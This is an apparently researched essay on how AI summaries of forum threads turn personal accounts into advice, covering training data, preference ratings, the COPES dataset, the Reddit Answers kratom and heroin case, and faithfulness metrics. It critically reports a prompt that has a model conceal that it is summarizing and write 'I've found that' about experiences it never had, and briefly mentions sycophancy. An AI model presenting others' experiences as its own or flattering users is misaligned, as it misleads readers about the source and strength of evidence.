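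Bratton and colleagues suspect that the problem is how exaggerated advice is defined. Suppose a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, and a press officer adds a reminder not to eat too much of it. The method counts the reminder as exaggeration, just as it would count "eat more chocolate". A similar problem arises when the audience changes, because a paper for doctors and a news story for patients may need to word the same advice differently. The Science Media Centre's guidelines for British press officers include the rule "don't suggest health advice if none has been offered", but some press officers and journalists told the researchers that adding sensible advice is sometimes their duty. In their next study, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), Bratton, Adams and colleagues left advice out and measured only causal claims,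 which they could check against each study's design.

### Why 18% and 2% are not comparable

The two studies counted different things, so the 18% for university press releases and the roughly 2% for language models don't show that press officers add advice more often. Sumner and colleagues counted any step up their scale as exaggeration, including a change from "doctors should offer statins" to "ask your doctor about statins". Under Peters and Chin-Yee's method, both sentences are recommendations, so this would not count as a change.

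The material also differed, because every press release concerned health, where there is often something to recommend, while half of the abstracts came from journals that also publish work with no obvious practical use. Sumner and colleagues compared each release with the whole paper, but the models' 2% comes from comparisons with abstracts, so it may include advice that the scientists gave later in the article. Press officers also usually work with the scientists, who may offer advice in conversation that they left out of the paper, while a model given only an abstract has no such source. A fair comparison would have press officers and models summarize the same papers for the same readers and measure both on the same scale.

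### What may be different for personal accounts

Neither method would work well on the magnesium thread. Sumner and colleagues recorded only the strongest advice in each text, and C's "Ask a pharmacist first" is at the top of their scale. A summary that read "Take magnesium to sleep better" would be at the same level, so they would record no exaggeration, even though the summary had replaced C's advice with advice that nobody gave. Peters and Chin-Yee's method would probably miss the change too, because they checked whether each text contained a recommendation, not whether the recommendations matched.

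Threads also contain far more advice than *Nature* abstracts, and some of it takes the form of stories. In the mental health posts that Govindarajan and colleagues checked, about 18% of the advice sentences were personal narrative. If a summary correctly reported that advice, a method designed for research papers would count it as added. Summaries of threads also have more advice to omit, so omissions could be more common than additions, as they were in most of the conditions that Peters and Chin-Yee tested.

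Models that discuss health often add a line such as "Talk to your doctor before starting a supplement." If no commenter wrote that, it is added advice, but it could protect a reader, whereas "Take magnesium" could harm one. A single rate that combined the two would be a poor measure of the danger.

Other differences could raise or lower the rate. Scientists word abstracts carefully, so a summary that stays close to the abstract's wording will also be cautious. A forum comment is worded less carefully and often replies to someone who wanted to know what to do, so a recommendation is a natural continuation. But one person's account of taking magnesium for two weeks is weaker evidence than a trial, and a model might be less likely to base a recommendation on it.

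Even a low rate could matter, because a thread contains many stories. If a model had an independent 2% chance of turning each story into advice, a summary of ten stories would have an 18% chance of containing some added advice.

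## Training, instructions and product design that favour advice

A model may turn a story into advice because of the examples and ratings developers trained it on, the instruction it received, or the product around it. These causes can also act together. Anyone can check whether a published prompt contains a request for advice. The role of training is harder to establish, because no study appears to have traced an unwanted recommendation in a summary back to particular training data.

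### Summaries that were already advice

Before general-purpose chatbots, researchers usually built a summarizer by training a model to produce the summary paired with each text. They needed many thousands of pairs, so they took them from websites, where the short version of a text is often advice or a verdict.

In the WikiHow dataset, from 2018, the text is the body of a how-to article. The target joins the opening sentences of its steps, which are mostly instructions, such as "Keep your bedroom dark." In datasets built from Reddit, the target is the line that the writer labeled "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". In some product-review datasets it is the review's headline, so the target for three paragraphs about blisters might be "Don't buy these." (These examples are invented.)

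The WikiHow target summaries contain the most instructions, but they do little to explain why models add advice. The articles are also instructions, so a model trained on them learns to shorten existing advice.

The Reddit and review pairs seem more likely to teach models to give advice. Suppose someone describes having a laptop stolen from a parked car and ends with "TL;DR: never leave your bag in the car." The writer is entitled to draw that moral, but the dataset's makers remove the line from the post and use it as the target, so the model is trained to produce a lesson that the remaining text may not contain. If the model later does the same with another person's story, it adds a moral that person never drew. Many TL;DR lines only retell the events or ask readers what to do, so these datasets also teach other habits.

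A model can also add advice when few of its training summaries contain any. The review summarizer that told shoe buyers to order half a size larger had learned from summaries that Bražinskas and colleagues commissioned, which were mostly plain descriptions. The older datasets therefore explain at most part of why systems from around 2020 gave advice. They explain even less about current chatbots, which developers train on far more text and then on people's judgments of their answers.

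### What human ratings could do

In one common method, raters compare two answers to the same request, and developers give each answer a score *r*, called its reward, that fits the raters' choices:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

They then train the model to earn a high reward while staying close to its earlier behavior. A setting called β controls how strongly training holds the model back. In theory, the ideal result of this training multiplies the odds of the model writing *a* rather than *b* by

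exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) / β)

Even a mild preference could therefore have a large effect. Suppose raters choose a summary with a tip over a plain report 60% of the time. The difference in reward is then ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a tip by about 58. A model that wrote one tip for every ten plain reports would then write nearly six tips for every plain report. Real training stops well short of this ideal, and raters wouldn't prefer the tip for every kind of text, but a mild preference can still teach a model to give advice.

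The available evidence on whether raters prefer a tip to a faithful report is indirect. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post they collected the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5. People who give advice in their daily work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counselors, then ranked the responses without knowing who had written them. These raters placed the models' replies above the Reddit comments, and the gap grew when they judged which response would help most in the long run.

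The raters also scored each reply on six statements, including whether it was likely to be effective, whether it was clear and thorough, and whether they would seek advice from the same source again. These questions are sensible for advice, but "I took magnesium for two weeks and slept better" would probably score badly on thoroughness, even if it is exactly what happened. If a developer used the same questions to rate summaries, a complete plan for better sleep would have an advantage over a plain account of three comments.

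Kumar and colleagues also had a model look for gaps in each reply and revise it. This simple step reliably improved the ratings, and human comments revised this way were rated highest overall. Filling gaps helps when the task is to advise someone, but in a summary it can add something that nobody in the source wrote.

Every reply the raters compared was an attempt to help someone who had asked for advice, so the study doesn't show that raters prefer advice to experience. Nor does it show that more advanced models give better advice, since GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to please people instead of being objective.

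There is also evidence that human ratings do not strongly favor advice in general. The four older chatbots that Peters and Chin-Yee tested with a simple prompt came from developers who train on human preferences, but the chatbots' summaries of research abstracts left out advice more often than they added it. If ratings do favor advice, the effect may appear mainly when someone seems to want help, as people in a forum thread often do.

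### How models answer people who want support

A model that has learned to answer requests for help may show the same habits when it summarizes a help thread. Researchers have measured these habits in some detail, but not in summaries.

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) divides supportive replies into ten "tactics", including advice, information, paraphrasing, validating feelings, and self-disclosure (sharing a similar experience of one's own). In the first study, three models and a group of people with a background in psychology answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Human annotators then marked every phrase that used a tactic.

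Most replies gave advice, whether a person or a model wrote them. Advice appeared in 89% of people's replies, 96% of GPT-4 Turbo's, 89% of Llama 3.1's and 99% of Qwen 2.5's. The models never told a story about themselves, while people did in 17% of their replies.

The second study used three newer models and 1,000 posts, with a language model doing the annotation. Advice appeared in 55% of the replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and 81% of those from Qwen3. Because the models, posts and annotation method all changed between the studies, the fall from over 90% doesn't prove that newer models are less likely to give advice. The results vary too much for a single figure to describe how often chatbots give advice.

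For comparison, Gueorguieva and colleagues took the highest-rated Reddit comment of at least 100 words under each post. These comments contained less advice than the human replies in the first study, and 68% included self-disclosure. The Reddit users had volunteered to answer and had often been through something similar, while the writers in the first study were recruited.

The models also arranged their replies in much the same order. The researchers gave each tactic a letter and searched the resulting strings for patterns, as a programmer might search text. Their shortest pattern was

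X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

X stands for expression of emotion, P for paraphrasing, V for validation, E for encouragement, A for advice and I for information. A question mark makes an item optional, and a plus sign allows any number of the items in the brackets, in any order. This invented reply fits the pattern because it uses the tactics X, P, V and A: "I'm sorry to hear that. You've been lying awake for weeks, and that would wear anyone down. Try going to bed at the same time every night."

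A longer version of the pattern, which adds further rounds of reassurance and advice, matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies in the first study and 60% to 83% in the second. It matched 40% of human replies in the first study and 6% in the second. A matching reply does not necessarily contain advice, because the pattern can also end with information or another paraphrase. Still, the replies usually move from sympathy to what the person could do.

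The absence of personal stories from a model's own answers may affect its summaries more than the amount of advice those answers contain. People can answer a question like "How do you sleep better?" by saying what worked for them, but a model has no experience of sleeping badly or taking magnesium. It has to either invent an experience or state the advice directly, and developers have good reason to discourage invention. If the model then summarizes a thread under that question as though it were answering the question itself, it may again state the advice directly and leave out the people who tried it.

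That explanation is plausible but untested. When a model summarizes a thread, it does have experiences to report, those of the commenters. An experiment could show the same model the same thread with and without the question, and count the recommendations in each summary.

### A prompt that asks for the conversion

In other cases, experience became advice because someone asked for it. In *Aligning with Lived Experience*, Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted models to answer posts in mental health forums more like experienced members would. They built a dataset, COPES, from Reddit threads written between 2011 and 2021, keeping only threads with at least three comments and only comments with a positive score. Further filtering left 4,455 posts from people seeking support.

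For each post, GPT-4.1 merged the comments into one reply. The prompt told the model to act as a Reddit user who gives "helpful, empathetic and actionable advice" and to favor good, actionable ideas, especially from people sharing their own experience. It also contained these rules:

- Do not invent advice. Every suggestion must be traceable to one of the comments.
- Never reveal that the reply summarizes a thread. The prompt bans phrases such as "commenters" and "others said".
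- "Own the knowledge" instead, with openings such as "A common trick is..." or "Have you tried...". The model may also write "I've found that..." to present a commenter's experience as general knowledge.

An invented reply to the magnesium thread shows what these rules allow: "Have you tried magnesium? I've found it can really help after a couple of weeks, especially if you cut out coffee too. Just check with a pharmacist first." The advice to check with a pharmacist comes from C. The magnesium can be traced to A, who described taking it but did not tell anyone else to. A rule that every suggestion must have a source can keep the model from adding melatonin, but it doesn't clearly stop the model from using a story as the source.

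The reply also makes the evidence look better than it is. It presents A's two changes, taking magnesium and giving up coffee, as tips that work well together, although giving up coffee was a reason to doubt that the magnesium helped. It leaves out B's "Did nothing for me", which contains no action to recommend. The real dataset would have excluded that comment even earlier, because Chandra and colleagues removed comments shorter than five words. The reply also uses "I've found", although the model that wrote it has never taken anything.

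The researchers then trained three small models to produce the merged replies from the original post, without the comments. A trained model can therefore write "I've found that magnesium helps" without a thread to draw on or a link for readers to follow.

The conversion was deliberate, so the results shouldn't be counted as a summarizer's mistakes. It also has a reasonable purpose. The researchers cite earlier work which found that almost 35% of posts on health-related Reddit forums get no answer, and many people can't get or afford professional care. In the test set, 472 of the 668 posts were labelled "social coping", which covers asking for advice or looking to others for help. Someone who writes such a post may prefer a usable suggestion to an accurate record of what three strangers did. But that person can't tell whose experience the suggestion is based on, or whether it is based on anyone's.

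### What the COPES score rewards

Chandra and colleagues mainly judged the trained models by a score called strategy alignment. To calculate it, they had another model extract every separate recommendation from a reply. The instructions required each one to contain an action verb and a single piece of advice. They then turned each recommendation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with recommendations from the merged replies to as many as ten similar posts. If **u** and **v** are two embeddings, their cosine similarity is

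cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

A recommendation counts as aligned if its similarity to at least one of the others is 0.8 or more. The score is in effect the share of a reply's recommendations that are aligned.

A reply that says only "I went through this too, and it was a long time before I slept normally" contains no recommendation, so it can't score. If the model adds "Try keeping a journal", that suggestion can score, but the shared experience still adds nothing to the total. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss support that consists mainly of personal stories or emotional validation. Such support is a large part of what people seek on these forums.

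The comparison with similar posts also makes the score a poor test of faithfulness to one thread. A model could recommend magnesium when nobody in the thread mentioned it and still get credit because commenters on a similar post did. The score is a fair measure of whether advice resembles a community's usual advice, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

Each model went through two training steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the merged replies more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favour a preferred answer over a rejected one, with β set to 0.1 as in the earlier example. The average scores were as follows.

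| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B Instruct | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The two general-purpose models improved by more than half, while MediPhi, which Microsoft had already adapted for medicine, hardly changed. Even the best models matched the community's recommendations only about half the time.

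DPO added almost nothing to SFT, and the rejected answers may help explain why. GPT-4.1 wrote those as well, under instructions to give at least three unhelpful suggestions. Both answers in a pair therefore usually contained advice, so the contrast taught the models to prefer good advice to bad but could not teach them when to report an experience instead. One category of rejected answer was a personal story that turned the conversation to the writer's own troubles ("That reminds me of when I went through something way worse"). People find such replies hurtful, but without examples of welcome stories presented as stories, a model could learn to avoid those too.

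The scores also don't show whether training made the models give more advice, because the researchers had already prompted them to offer "concrete, practical and actionable suggestions" before training. The scores do show a change in which advice the models gave.

According to the paper's abstract, training heavily favoured problem-focused recommendations (practical steps to change the situation) and suppressed emotion-focused ones (ways to soothe oneself). In the detailed results, the general-purpose models did shift towards practical steps overall, but in replies to posts about trauma and abuse, emotion-focused advice was the most common kind for all three models after training, followed by practical steps. Compared with the untrained versions, the share of emotion-focused advice in these replies rose by 2.8% for Qwen and 15.1% for MediPhi but fell by 20.8% for Gemma under SFT.

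We should expect a shift towards practical steps from a prompt that asks for "actionable" ideas, since seeing a therapist or trying a medication is easier to phrase as an action than being patient with oneself. The shift may also reflect what Reddit users recommended. A second dataset built with a neutral prompt would have separated the two explanations, but the researchers didn't build one. They describe COPES as a research benchmark and warn that a better score is not evidence that a model is safe to use for support.

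### Kratom and heroin in Reddit Answers

In October 2025, 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported on Reddit Answers, the search feature that Goyal and colleagues later audited. Reddit was showing AI-written "Related Answers" beneath posts in its mobile app. One in r/FamilyMedicine, a forum about medical practice, was titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids" and suggested kratom, a plant extract that is illegal in some US states. The US Food and Drug Administration warns people not to use kratom because of risks that include liver damage, seizures and addiction.

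A healthcare worker who tested the feature also asked it about medical uses of heroin. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quotes this person's post at length, and Futurism's *Reddit’s AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids* gives the wording of the heroin answer. With both articles, readers can distinguish what the system itself wrote from what users had written and how reporters interpreted it.

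| | Kratom | Heroin |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own voice | The title, "Approaches to pain management without opioids" | Heroin and other strong narcotics "are sometimes used in pain management", though this is controversial and strictly regulated |
| What came from users | A cited post that, according to the healthcare worker, urged people to stop prescribed drugs and take high-dose kratom | One user's report that heroin saved their life but led to addiction, with the quotation "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances" |
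| What the press called it | The answer "suggested users try kratom" | "Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin" |

The heroin answer does not tell anyone to take heroin. It attributes the experience to "one Redditor", says the person was "claiming" the benefit, and mentions the addiction. By the standards of the magnesium thread, that part is a fairly careful experience report. The answer may even be milder than its source, because the healthcare worker wrote that the cited post encouraged people to give up prescribed medication and use heroin instead. If that is right, the system lost advice by reporting it as an experience, and the headline describes the opposite error.

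The fault in the answer is more obvious in the sentence it attributes to no one, which says heroin is "sometimes used in pain management." That is true in Britain, where doctors prescribe heroin for severe pain under the name diamorphine, but in the United States the drug has no accepted medical use. The healthcare worker had asked about medical indications for heroin. The answer didn't say where its general claim held, and it followed the claim with a story of someone whose life heroin had saved, which a reader could easily take as confirmation.

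The same test produced a second answer about heroin, which warned about addiction and linked to crisis and recovery services. Most coverage focused on the alarming answer.

The kratom case is closer to added advice, but it depends on wording. The answer gave advice of its own if it told readers to try kratom, but only reported a user's advice if it said that the user recommended it. With either wording, the heading "Approaches to pain management" makes every item under it look like something a patient could do, and would do so even for a story about kratom whose writer had recommended nothing.

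Reporters also blurred these distinctions, which shows that a personal story can become a recommendation without a language model. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* describes the system itself as suggesting that people stop their prescriptions and take high-dose kratom, although the healthcare worker had attributed that suggestion to the cited post. KnowTechie's *Reddit’s new AI bot recommends heroin for pain relief* goes further and puts the words "Have you tried heroin?" in quotation marks. The article later says that the chatbot "basically" said this, but the comment it quotes is the user's statement that heroin had saved their life.

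The answer can still do harm. The healthcare worker's main complaint was that readers could think the forum endorsed whatever appeared under its posts. A stranger's account of heroin carries a different weight in a forum for family doctors than in the thread where it was written. Moderators also couldn't turn the feature off. So even a faithful report can work as advice because of where a company puts it.

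Reddit's response fits this diagnosis. A spokesperson told 404 Media that related answers on sensitive topics would no longer appear on post pages, but the statement included nothing about how the system words its answers or chooses its sources. The moderators of r/FamilyMedicine kept a warning at the top of the forum telling users to disregard anything Reddit Answers produced.

### Why people want these features anyway

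People benefit from reading about others in their position, even though some answers are bad. Another patient can describe the first week of a treatment, for example, which a doctor's explanation of its average effect may not cover. *Reddit offers insights from its Health Summit event* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Reddit presented data on how much its users turn to one another for medical advice and diagnoses. Reddit has a commercial interest in that finding, but the results of Gueorguieva and colleagues are consistent with it, since about two-thirds of the top-rated comments they studied included the writer's own experience.

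A chatbot can't supply such experience itself, so a tool that finds and condenses real accounts offers something an ordinary chatbot reply does not. It can also spare a sick person from reading 200 comments. Favorable accounts will still be over-represented, just as they are for someone who reads the whole thread.

Google made this case when it launched a search feature called "What People Suggest" in March 2025. The feature used AI to sort comments from online discussions into themes, with links to the originals. Google said that people want reliable medical information from experts but also value hearing from others with similar experiences. Its example was a person with arthritis who wants to know how others with the condition exercise. In March 2026, Google confirmed that it had removed the feature.

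The name of Google's "What People Suggest" feature doesn't quite match its example question, "How do others with arthritis exercise?" The question is a request for experiences, and a good answer might be that several people swim and one gave up running. The heading alone turns those experiences into recommendations to swim or to give up running.

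## Why faithfulness scores miss added advice, and a test that would count it

Developers who want to reduce added advice in their summaries need a way to count it. They usually check summaries with automatic faithfulness scores, which researchers designed mainly to catch factual errors such as a wrong name or an invented date. These scores are based on word comparison, entailment tests, questions about the text or a language model's judgment. None of these methods reliably detects added advice such as "Take magnesium to sleep better."

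### Shared words

The oldest scores, such as ROUGE, count the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote for the same source. If the summary has *s* words, the reference has *r* and they share *m*, a simple version of the score is

F1 = 2*m* / (*s* + *r*)

Suppose the reference is "One commenter took magnesium and slept better."

| Summary | Shared words | Score |
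|---|---|---|
| "One commenter took magnesium and slept worse." | 6 | 0.86 |
| "Take magnesium to sleep better." | 2 | 0.33 |
| "A user's nights improved on a mineral supplement." | 0 | 0 |

The false summary gets the best score and the faithful paraphrase gets the worst. The instruction scores low only because "take" and "sleep" are spelled differently from "took" and "slept". Newer versions compare embeddings instead of spellings, which raises the paraphrase's score but probably raises the instruction's too, since "take magnesium" and "took magnesium" share a topic.

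### Entailment

An entailment score takes three steps. A program splits the summary into sentences, a model estimates how likely it is that the source entails each one, and the program averages the results:

score = (1/*n*) ∑ P(source entails sentence *i*)

An instruction such as "Take magnesium to sleep better" is neither true nor false, so the definition of entailment doesn't determine what score it should get. An entailment model still gives it one, because the model has to divide its probability among the labels it learned, typically entailment, contradiction and neutral.

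One solution is to turn the instruction into a statement before scoring it. *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation* (2020) discusses a theory that "Do X" implies "X should be done". The thread doesn't entail "You should take magnesium", so a good entailment model would reject the summary. But the paper points out that the conversion fails for "Look how bad the system is", where the speaker mainly means that the system is bad. Someone could similarly convert our instruction into "Magnesium improves sleep." If the source were a report of a good trial, that statement might pass even though nobody in the report had recommended anything.

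Entailment tests can also miss changes to "should" sentences. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on inferences about obligation and permission, including Ross's paradox. In standard deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation, "You must ask a pharmacist" entails "You must ask a pharmacist or a friend", because anyone who does the first also does the second. A summary that changed C's advice to "Ask a pharmacist or a friend first" would therefore pass a strict entailment test, even though C never suggested that asking a friend would be enough.

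That benchmark starts from sentences that already state what someone must or may do. No published test seems to give entailment models a personal account and an instruction based on it, so we don't know what scores such instructions usually get.

Reported advice is easier in principle, because a model can check it against the thread, but older models often handled attribution badly. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) included sentences such as "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", which doesn't entail that the lawyer saw the banker. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) placed statements under 23 expressions that, like "believe", leave their truth open. This should have changed the answer from "entailment" to "neutral", but GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT answered "entailment" more often than before. GPT-4 answered it less often than before, but still made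 the mistake frequently. A score with this weakness would accept "Magnesium improves sleep" as a summary of "My sister believes magnesium improves sleep."

Averaging can hide the instruction even if the model scores it low. If a summary has nine accurate sentences that score 0.95 each and one instruction that scores 0.05, the average is 0.86, which looks like the score of a good summary with slightly loose wording.

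### Questions and answers

Another kind of score is based on questions about the summary. A program picks out a phrase from the summary, such as "magnesium", and writes a question that the phrase answers. A second program answers the question from the source, and the score is the share of answers that match the summary's phrases.

For our instruction, the question might be "What should you take to sleep better?" Magnesium is the only remedy in the thread, so the program will probably answer "magnesium" and give the summary a perfect score. The question assumes that the thread recommends something, and the test doesn't check that assumption. A more careful program could answer that the thread doesn't say what anyone should take, but only if it detected the false assumption.

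Some systems also write questions from the source and try to answer them from the summary. The question "What had the commenter stopped drinking?" would show that the summary left out the coffee. But a summary could mention the coffee and still tell the reader to take magnesium.

### Language models as judges

A language model judge can read the whole thread and explain its verdict, so it has the best chance of noticing that nobody recommended magnesium. Whether it counts the added recommendation as an error depends partly on its instructions. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) told a judge that a summary is consistent if the document entails it, "either stated or implied". That wording allows one judge to object that A only described an experience, and another to decide that A's story implies a recommendation.

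Koupaee and colleagues noticed that models often missed an error but could explain it correctly once told that the summary was unfaithful. They used this in MADISSE, a system in which four copies of a model debate whether a summary is faithful for up to three rounds. Two are assigned to start from the view that it is, and two from the view that it isn't. If they still disagree, more copies read the arguments and decide.

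The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries that a judge accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. On summaries of meetings, a single Llama 3 judge scored 68.2%, one debate scored 75.1%, and three parallel debates scored up to 78.1%. The debates rejected more of the unfaithful summaries, but also more of the faithful ones.

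Some of the disagreements had no right answer, because a sentence was faithful on one reasonable interpretation and unfaithful on another. The researchers sorted the causes of this ambiguity into 16 types. One type, "non-assertion", covers sentences that make no clear claim, including questions, fragments, commands and requests. "Take magnesium to sleep better" belongs to this type because it is a command, but the researchers' printed examples are only a question ("Will the new zoning law really solve the housing crisis?") and a fragment ("Promising economic indicators").

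This classification captures a problem that entailment scores miss, but Koupaee and colleagues then recommend filtering out ambiguous sentences before judging faithfulness, which makes added advice harder to find. If a summary has nine accurate sentences and one instruction, the filter removes the instruction and the remaining nine get a perfect score. Filtering does make the scores agree better with human judgments, so it would make sense to keep the filter and check the removed non-assertions separately for advice.

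The non-assertion label is also rare in the data. Linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries, found 131 ambiguous ones, and used the label only twice. There is little reason to tell readers to do anything in a summary of a council meeting, so the data can't show how the system would handle forum advice. Rewording a recommendation slightly could also change its category. "Magnesium is worth trying" is a statement, so an annotator might label it an inference from common sense or from a value judgment.

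### What a judge's checklist can catch

Some researchers replace the single verdict with a list of narrower questions. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a model write 30 questions for checking summaries, under five headings such as "Factual Accuracy" and "Certainty Calibration". A judge rates the summary from 1 to 10 on each question, and a program averages the ratings under each heading. A small neural network, trained on human-labeled English examples, then turns the five averages into a verdict.

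At least nine of the 30 questions concern certainty, such as whether the summary drops hedges or presents a possibility as a fact, and several concern attribution. None covers whether the summary recommends something the source does not. The table shows which questions should flag each of four invented summaries of the magnesium thread.

| Summary | Questions that should catch it |
|---|---|
| "One commenter recommends magnesium." | Does it attribute an opinion or statement to someone who didn't express it? |
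| "Magnesium improves sleep." | Does it add a causal relationship? Does it exaggerate the scope of a finding? |
| "Take magnesium to sleep better." | Does it omit an important qualification, such as the coffee? |
| "Try magnesium. One commenter slept better after two weeks on it, having also given up coffee. Another noticed no effect. A third got an upset stomach and advised asking a pharmacist first." | None |

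The last summary keeps every caveat and attributes every experience correctly. Its only fault is that it opens with a recommendation, "Try magnesium." A judge might still mark this as an unsupported claim, but only after classifying the recommendation as a claim.

The checklist works well for its intended purpose. With one large judge model, it reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.9% on news summaries in eight languages other than English, compared with 72.0% for RocketEval and 71.5% for CheckEval, two earlier checklist methods. But the labels in that test only record whether a summary is faithful, so the result doesn't measure how well the checklist detects added advice.

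It is easy to add the question "Does the summary recommend anything to the reader that nobody in the source recommends?", but the answer should have its own score. If that score were averaged with those of five other questions under a heading, a summary that lost nine points for added advice would lose only 1.5 points on the heading's average.

### Programs that detect advice

Researchers have also built programs that look for advice directly. Li, Wang and Yu (2021), in *Detecting Health Advice in Medical Research Literature*, collected 5,982 sentences from the conclusions of medical abstracts and sorted them into three groups:

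- Strong advice makes a straightforward recommendation, as in "Nurses should assess patient decision-making styles".
- Weak advice hints at a change or presents an option, for example that certain adolescents "may need careful clinical screening".
- No advice covers findings, background and suggestions for further research.

About 60% of the sentences contained no advice, 25% contained weak advice and 15% contained strong advice. Two annotators agreed closely on a sample of 100, with a kappa of 0.86. The best model was BioBERT, a version of BERT trained further on biomedical text. Its average F1 across the three groups was 0.93 out of 1.

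Most of its errors were mix-ups between weak advice and no advice. It also misclassified some sentences that used the usual words for advice but gave none to patients or doctors, such as "Further investigations should address the rationale" for a certain kind of care. Forum posts contain similar sentences, such as "I should have slept better," which uses "should" but doesn't recommend anything.

Two years later, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested general-purpose chatbots on the same task in *Evaluation of ChatGPT Family of Models for Biomedical Reasoning and Classification*. GPT-4 scored between 0.65 and 0.77 when its prompt included worked examples, depending on which part of the papers the sentences came from. BioBERT, trained on only a fifth of the data, scored between 0.80 and 0.90. A simple program that counted words, ignoring their order, did about as well as GPT-4.

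Those scores are out of date, because the models of 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4. Researchers have also changed their methods. The recent studies of Reddit replies by Gueorguieva and colleagues and by Chandra and colleagues used a general-purpose model, rather than a specially trained classifier, to mark or extract the advice. Such a model can easily take the question and the rest of the thread as input, which the 2021 classifier was not given.

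However, if a model identifies the advice, its judgments need to be checked against people's. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) examines how words such as "should" and "must" bias models' judgments about what people are obliged to do. Counting these words instead would be no safer. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that AI-written text differs from human writing especially in its use of "should", "have to" and "had to", so a count might measure a model's style instead of its advice. The same paper cites evidence that "you should" influences people's sense of what is expected more than a description does, which is one reason the change from report to recommendation matters.

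A test for added advice has to check the source as well as the summary, since the source may have given the same advice. Wright and Augenstein (2021) made a similar comparison in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*. They used 663 pairs of sentences, each with the main conclusion of a research abstract and the matching sentence from a press release. The release exaggerated the conclusion in 144 pairs, understated it in 113 and matched it in 406. These labels are based on how strongly each sentence claims a cause. The studies that supplied the data had also labeled advice, but Wright and Augenstein didn't use those labels.

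When a model compared both sentences directly to judge whether the release exaggerated, its best F1 was 47 out of 100. When a model rated the strength of each sentence separately and a program compared the ratings, F1 was 57 with similarly little training data and 61 with much more. The second method did better partly because the researchers had also produced the correct answers by comparing strength ratings. Still, the result suggests labeling the source and the summary separately before comparing them.

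In a later thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, Wright (2022) argued that true-or-false verdicts miss many of the subtle ways information changes in science journalism. Wright proposed finding texts that discuss the same information and measuring how it changes between them. A test for added advice can work the same way.

### A proposed test

The following test is a proposal that nobody has run, and its numbers are invented.

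1. Collect sources together with the questions or titles that prompted them, and have a model summarize each one.
2. Give annotators each source with its question, but without the summary. They list every action that someone recommends, who recommends it, how firmly and on what conditions. They mark a story as "unclear" if it might be a suggestion.
3. Have other annotators list the recommendations in each summary, noting whether the summary attributes each one to someone or issues it in its own voice.
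4. Match the two lists and record what was added, lost or changed.

Separate annotators are important because someone who has just read "Take magnesium" may see a suggestion in A's story that they would otherwise have missed. For the original thread and our one-line summary, the record would be:

| Action | In the thread | In the summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take magnesium | A did it, and it is unclear whether A suggests it | Issued advice | Added if A was only reporting; otherwise A's suggestion has lost its source |
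| Ask a pharmacist first | C recommends it | Missing | Lost |

Now suppose we do this for 200 sources, of which 50 contain advice, and set the unclear cases aside for the moment.

| | Summary without advice | Summary with advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source without advice | 138 | 12 | 150 |
| Source with advice | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The model added advice to 12 of the 150 sources that had none (8%) and removed it from 10 of the 50 that had some (20%). Those 22 changes nearly cancel out in the total number of texts that contain advice, which rises only from 50 to 52, so someone who compared only the totals might conclude that the model hardly changes anything.

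Dividing both counts by 200 would make the losses look like the smaller problem. With samples of this size, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 5% to 13% for added advice and from about 11% to 33% for lost advice.

In the 40 pairs with advice on both sides, the summary may not give the same advice as the source. Suppose 25 of these summaries report the advice correctly, 10 keep it but no longer attribute it to anyone, and 5 replace it with something nobody recommended. In total, 17 summaries then add advice, and the summaries omit the advice from 15 of the 50 sources. Annotators should therefore list the recommended actions, which neither Peters and Chin-Yee nor Sumner and colleagues did. Researchers can then also count "Ask your doctor" separately from "Take magnesium".

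### How far to trust the labels

People often disagree about whether a story is meant as advice, so the unclear cases could change the result. Suppose the annotators could have marked 20 of the 150 sources without advice as unclear, and 8 of the 12 additions came from those 20. The overall rate of added advice would be 8%, but the rate would be 3% (4 of 130) for the clear sources and 40% (8 of 20) for the unclear ones. The overall rate alone would not show that the model has a problem with ambiguous stories more than a general habit of giving advice.

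Discussion can make labels more consistent. When linguists marked ambiguity for Koupaee and colleagues, their kappa rose from about 0.40 to about 0.73 after two experts reviewed every case. But the higher figure partly reflects the experts' decisions, and consistent labels can still be wrong. Researchers should therefore also publish the agreement measured before discussion.

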